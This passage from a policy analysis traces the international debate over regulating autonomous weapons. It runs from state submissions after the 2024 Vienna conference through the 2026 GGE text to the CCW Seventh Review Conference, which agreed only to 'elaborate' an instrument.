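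Australia and Brazil can both be right, since the law can require human control implicitly without doing so expressly. But Australia's point is awkward for opponents of a treaty, because if the law does not expressly require human control and states believe it should, they have a reason to write the rule down. Israel avoids this difficulty by denying that human control is a legal necessity. The United Kingdom cannot, because it maintains both that there must always be enough human involvement for "meaningful human control" and that the law has no gap. It relies on existing law to require that control, while Israel reads the same law as not requiring it.

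Russia objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself, which it said had no legal bearing and only politicised the talks. It accepted that people should have control over these weapons, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It would also define autonomous weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition", which would apparently leave out loitering munitions such as the Harpy. On those terms, Russia could accept the principle of human control without much change to the weapons it builds.

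Russia also wrote that the principles of humanity and the public conscience cannot be the sole sufficient ground for restricting a weapon. This is almost a direct reply to Austria's use of the Martens Clause, but Austria had not claimed that they were, since it also gave legal and security reasons.

China objected that "blanket bans or restrictions" would weaken states' legitimate defence, and even their right to use the technology peacefully. This objection doesn't apply to the ban Austria proposed, because the two-tier approach would leave many autonomous weapons legal. It has more force against the second tier, whose strictness Austria had left open. China's own plan was similar in outline. It would prohibit "unacceptable" systems through a legal instrument modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, and require risk-reduction measures for the others. China also conceded that it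 was uncertain whether existing IHL was adequate, which neither the UK nor the US did.

Several governments argued that autonomy could make war less harmful. The United States cited greater precision, Russia the errors that human operators make under mental or physical strain, and India the potential for better compliance with IHL. It is fair to criticise the summary for leaving this argument out. Canada noted that the 2023 resolution had recognised the promise of new technologies for protecting civilians in conflict, while the summary mentioned only their promise for human welfare in general. Switzerland, which supported new rules, acknowledged that autonomy might help to protect civilians under certain conditions. The possible benefit is a reason to regulate such weapons carefully rather than ban them all, and Austria could have included it without weakening its case.

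### Hoppenbrouwers's case for a more lenient treaty

Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern at the VCDNP, criticised the conference's strategy in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* summarises his argument. He saw the conference as an attempt to push states to break with the existing talks, which were too slow for those that wanted a strict treaty. He argued that if those states went ahead without regard for the hesitant ones, they could fatally damage the talks and still end up with a treaty of little practical effect.

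Without the governments that build autonomous weapons, a treaty would mostly restrict countries that had no plans to build them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were all missing from the first list of 20.

Hoppenbrouwers therefore advised supporters of a strict treaty to stay in the existing talks and aim for a more lenient binding instrument, with stricter voluntary measures alongside it. The hesitant states might accept modest legal duties and could adopt further limits without being bound by them.

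Minor had argued in Vienna for going ahead. If willing states do not make rules, she said, the countries that use these weapons will set the norms by their practice, which could lead to a race to the bottom. On this view, a treaty can influence even states that have not joined, by establishing what behaviour is acceptable. Neither side can prove its prediction in advance. Minor's argument depends on outsiders caring about the norm, while Hoppenbrouwers's depends on the hesitant states accepting a binding text if it is mild enough.

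The replies to the Secretary-General give only limited support for that second hope. Japan did not want legally binding provisions, and Russia considered even "rules of conduct" premature. An instrument lenient enough for the United States or the United Kingdom to accept might do little more than restate existing law. The stricter half of the package would then be voluntary, the kind of measure Human Rights Watch had dismissed. Hoppenbrouwers admitted that his approach would be very difficult and that even complete success might not give the treaty's supporters what they wanted.

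### Testing the "strong convergence"

The replies also offer a way to check Austria's claim of "strong convergence". Automated Decision Research counted 91 replies by August. Of these, 58 came from states, groups of states or international organisations. Single states sent 49 of the 58, and the other nine were collective texts.

| Position | Submissions, out of 58 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of prohibitions and/or regulations | 47 | 81% |
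| A standard of human control | 36 | 62% |
| Clear support for a legally binding instrument | 35 | 60% |
| CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum | 27 | 47% |
| Need for a ban on systems that target people | 12 | 21% |

Automated Decision Research at one point describes all 58 submissions as coming from individual states, although its own count includes nine collective texts. The error affects the share of individual submissions that supported a binding instrument. If none of the nine collective texts were among the 35 supporting submissions, the share is 35 of 49, or 71 per cent. If all nine were, it falls to 26 of 49, or 53 per cent. The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, because regional groups had been among the strongest supporters of a treaty.

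The collective texts distort the tally in other ways too. The Ibero-American communiqué represents 22 countries but is a single submission. Costa Rica, however, sent its own reply and also supports that communiqué, the draft CCW protocol and the Chair's Summary. The summary is among the submissions that Automated Decision Research reviewed, so it seems to count as evidence for the convergence that Austria claimed in it.

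Any such tally is also limited because only about a quarter of UN members replied individually, and those with strong opinions were more likely to reply. Automated Decision Research warned of possible translation errors, and its entry on China appears to contain one. It lists China as seeking a legal instrument on "acceptable" weapons, whereas in the UN's English translation China wanted an instrument to prohibit unacceptable ones.

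Even so, the figures support part of Austria's claim. Many states, including opponents of a treaty, agreed on the two-tier structure. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom had jointly proposed draft articles that follow it, but the first tier of their draft contains only weapons that IHL already rules out by their nature. France and Italy, which wanted a binding protocol, also defined their prohibitions by reference to IHL. The figure of 47 does not separate these positions from more ambitious ones. Because of the words "and/or", it can also include governments that wanted regulation without any new ban.

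Austria had also claimed convergence on prohibiting "ethically unacceptable" weapons. Automated Decision Research did not count support for this, and the closest figure is the 12 submissions on systems that target people. That figure may slightly understate how many governments wanted to stop autonomous weapons from targeting people. Pakistan, for example, proposed that the autonomous weapons that remain legal should attack only objects that are military by nature, which would protect people without a separate ban. Yet even if another dozen submissions had proposed the same, the total would still have been less than half of the 58.

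## From the UN record to the review conference (May 2024 to November 2026)

Austria dated its reply to the Secretary-General 24 May 2024, one day before the cut-off for his report. The UN General Assembly published the report on 1 July as document A/79/88, with Austria's reply and the Chair's Summary in the first annex. Replies sent after the cut-off appeared only on a UN website. By meeting the deadline, Austria got the Chair's Summary, which nobody had negotiated, into an official UN document. Inclusion in the annex does not amount to endorsement, and the same annex contains Russia's and Israel's replies.

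### What the Secretary-General concluded

The body of the report summarizes the governments' replies without attributing opinions to particular states. Guterres added six paragraphs of his own conclusions at the end.

Most of the summary's points appear in the digest. Governments wrote that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, that AWS could set off an arms race or reach terrorist groups, and that biased algorithms could harm marginalised people most. The digest's words "many" and "several" roughly indicate how common each view was, though it does not define them. "Many" states stressed human control over the use of force and supported the two-tier approach. Only "several" found the targeting of people unethical or stressed the importance of the Martens Clause. This fits Automated Decision Research's count of the replies, in which a standard of human control had three times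 as much support as a ban on systems that target people.

The digest's version of the two-tier approach includes only weapons that nobody can use lawfully in the first tier and leaves out Austria's other category, the "ethically unacceptable" ones. Several governments went further than Austria on the Martens Clause. Austria had treated the clause as a reason to make new law, while these governments thought that using autonomous weapons without human control would probably violate it. The digest also lists the possible military and humanitarian benefits of autonomy, which the summary omits.

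The overlap does not show that governments took these points from the summary. Many of the points had been circulating for years, and the digest cites the GGE's 2023 report, from a year before Vienna, for the convergence on two tiers. The only clear sign of the conference in the digest is a sentence noting that several states had referred to it and to the regional meetings, and that sentence does not mention the summary.

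Guterres's own conclusions are also close to Austria's position. He wrote of "a strong sense that time is running out" for preventive action, which resembles Austria's point that the "preventive window" is closing, and he wanted urgent steps to preserve human control. But his call for a legally binding instrument by 2026 cannot have come from the Vienna conference, because he had already made it before then.

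He took a much firmer position on the targeting of people than Austria had in the summary, calling it "a moral line that must not be crossed". He also wanted international law to ban machines with the power and discretion to take human lives.

The ban Guterres proposed for the treaty itself is narrower, at least as worded. It would cover weapons that operate with no human control or supervision "and that cannot be used in compliance with" IHL. Read literally, this covers only weapons that meet both conditions, so a government could keep an uncontrolled weapon by arguing that it has some lawful use. Given his other remarks, Guterres probably meant two separate categories, but the wording would be a poor basis for a treaty article.

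He urged the CCW's members to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible and encouraged the General Assembly to keep considering the subject, without choosing between the rival forums. He also suggested informal consultations on his report.

### Consultations and votes in New York

The Assembly provided for such consultations in resolution 79/62, which it adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025 and were open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW. One session dealt with the regional and global conferences on autonomous weapons, of which Vienna was one. Austria used the meetings to develop ideas it had only sketched in the summary, such as the accountability gap. The consultations gave these arguments a wider audience but no new legal standing, because they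 had no power to adopt rules.

In October 2025 Austria and 20 other states submitted another draft resolution, which the UN General Assembly circulated on 14 October. The First Committee approved it in November by 156 votes to 5. Ten of the 21 initial sponsors had been on the first list of states associated with the Chair's Summary. This overlap suggests a fairly stable group of governments, but it is only weak evidence that the summary influenced them, since several had been working for a treaty before the conference.

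The Assembly's demands became more specific in 2026. On 29 October the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The 2023 resolution, which did not mention negotiations, had received almost the same vote in the committee, so the more demanding request did not noticeably reduce support.

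The opponents had changed, though. India, Mali and Niger no longer voted against, while the United States, Israel and North Korea had joined Russia and Belarus in doing so. The United States and Russia opposed the resolution even though it left the negotiating to the CCW, which should have reassured governments that feared a rival process in New York.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

In Geneva, meanwhile, the GGE's Dutch chair had been drafting a "rolling text" of treaty elements, which he revised from session to session. In November 2025 five countries submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 states that regarded the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The list published by the United Nations (2025) includes Austria, as well as Germany, Brazil and Mexico, which had not been among the first to join the summary. By 4 September 2026 the group had grown to 76 states, 70 of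 them CCW parties, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria was among the most active delegations in these talks, and only Russia spoke more often at the March 2026 session.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari called the report "a significant diplomatic breakthrough", while Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, considered it heavily watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the group had at last produced the elements its mandate required but had given up much of what Austria wanted from them.

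| Subject | Chair's Summary, April 2024 | GGE text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | No further human intervention after activation; need not be lethal | No intervention by a person operating the system; capable of causing loss of life |
| Human control | "Must prevail in the use of force" | Keeps human judgement and control |
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | Prohibit | Keeps restrictions on them |
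| Ethics | A separate ground for prohibition | No reference |
| Predictability and explainability | Users must sufficiently understand the weapon and the likely outcome | No reference |
| Applicable law | IHL and IHRL | IHL only |
| Form of the rules | "International legal instrument" | "An instrument" of undecided nature |

The two points that remained, human control and limits on weapons that cannot comply with the law, had the broadest support in 2024, and the GGE had discussed both before Vienna. The final text can therefore be explained without the summary. Human control may have survived in a weaker form. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh21 (한겨레21) reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control and protection had dropped out of the text, though its headline describes a lower threshold for control rather than none.

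The omissions matter because Austria's argument depended on what was left out. Without ethics, the argument loses its objection based on dignity. Losing predictability weakens it more, because Austria's case for human control assumed that users could foresee the outcome. If only IHL applies, the rules will not cover peacetime policing.

Before the March 2026 session, Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants had already complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. By then the chair was urging governments not to introduce new ideas, because he wanted a finished text for the review conference in November.

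The endorsements by 76 states cannot count as approval of the changes made in the final days, because they applied to drafts that were on the table between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, when the final session began. The same is true of the endorsement by Guterres and the ICRC's president, who on 25 August called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

The definition creates a further difficulty. The adopted text describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Under the older wording, Sari explains, a military weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. The chair said the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another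 may confirm it and a third device may attack, and these roles can change during an operation. Assets that are not themselves weapons could then become part of an autonomous weapon and might need a legal review. It would also be harder for anyone to understand "the weapon" in the way Austria considered essential, because its parts would not be fixed in advance.

### The Seventh Review Conference

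The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The GGE's mandate was about to run out, and the convention's 128 parties had to decide what should follow.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty negotiated within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. They proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

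Both proposals were consistent with the commitment at the end of the Chair's Summary, whose first list of endorsers included Peru and three of the seven countries. But Peru had already co-sponsored a draft CCW protocol in 2022, and Austria had been pressing for a binding instrument well before it wrote the summary. The summary recorded this policy and may have helped keep its supporters united, but they would very probably have made such proposals without it.

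Support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Automated Decision Research's figure of 130 is higher because it includes every state that has expressed general support since monitoring began. Some of these states must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message, and the ICRC warned on 18 November that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

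The United States, Russia and Israel opposed legally binding rules, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The United States and Russia had earlier made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

On the first morning of the conference, Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes the dispute as one over observer rights. The parties met informally all week, and Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that they never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

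Løvold's account of the closed talks shows how the consensus rule affected the mandate. Most states initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but the wording changed repeatedly as they tried to bring Russia and the United States on board:

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in square brackets, the sign of disputed text, with weaker alternatives |
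| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no prohibitions or restrictions |

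The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They did not settle whether it would be legally binding or what it would contain, and any party can still block its adoption.

The verb matters less than it may seem, because the committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's new mandate specifies only "an instrument", which could be a set of guidelines. Austria lost more from the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions", because those words were the closest the draft came to Austria's two tiers.

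The outcome still went a little further than the GGE's previous mandate. In 2023 states had asked for "elements of an instrument", and they now asked for the instrument itself. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the outcome as opening a path towards an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it watered-down and blamed opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

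Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Løvold held both Russia and the United States responsible, although in his account the last objections, to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", reportedly came from Russia, whose head of delegation was said to lack instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had helped weaken the earlier drafts and got the non-committal process it wanted without having to make the final objection.

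Campaigners sharply criticised the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years, and Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay put civilians at risk. Her organisation had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that didn't specify an outcome, but they accepted such a mandate. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, had argued for compromise on the last scheduled day, saying that leaving with no deal would be "terrible for the world".

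Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. The usual model for doing so is the Oslo Process, in which willing governments left the convention's deadlocked talks and negotiated the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Rauf thought a similar process for autonomous weapons would depend on what the CCW produced in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority had the political will to leave if the CCW produced nothing.
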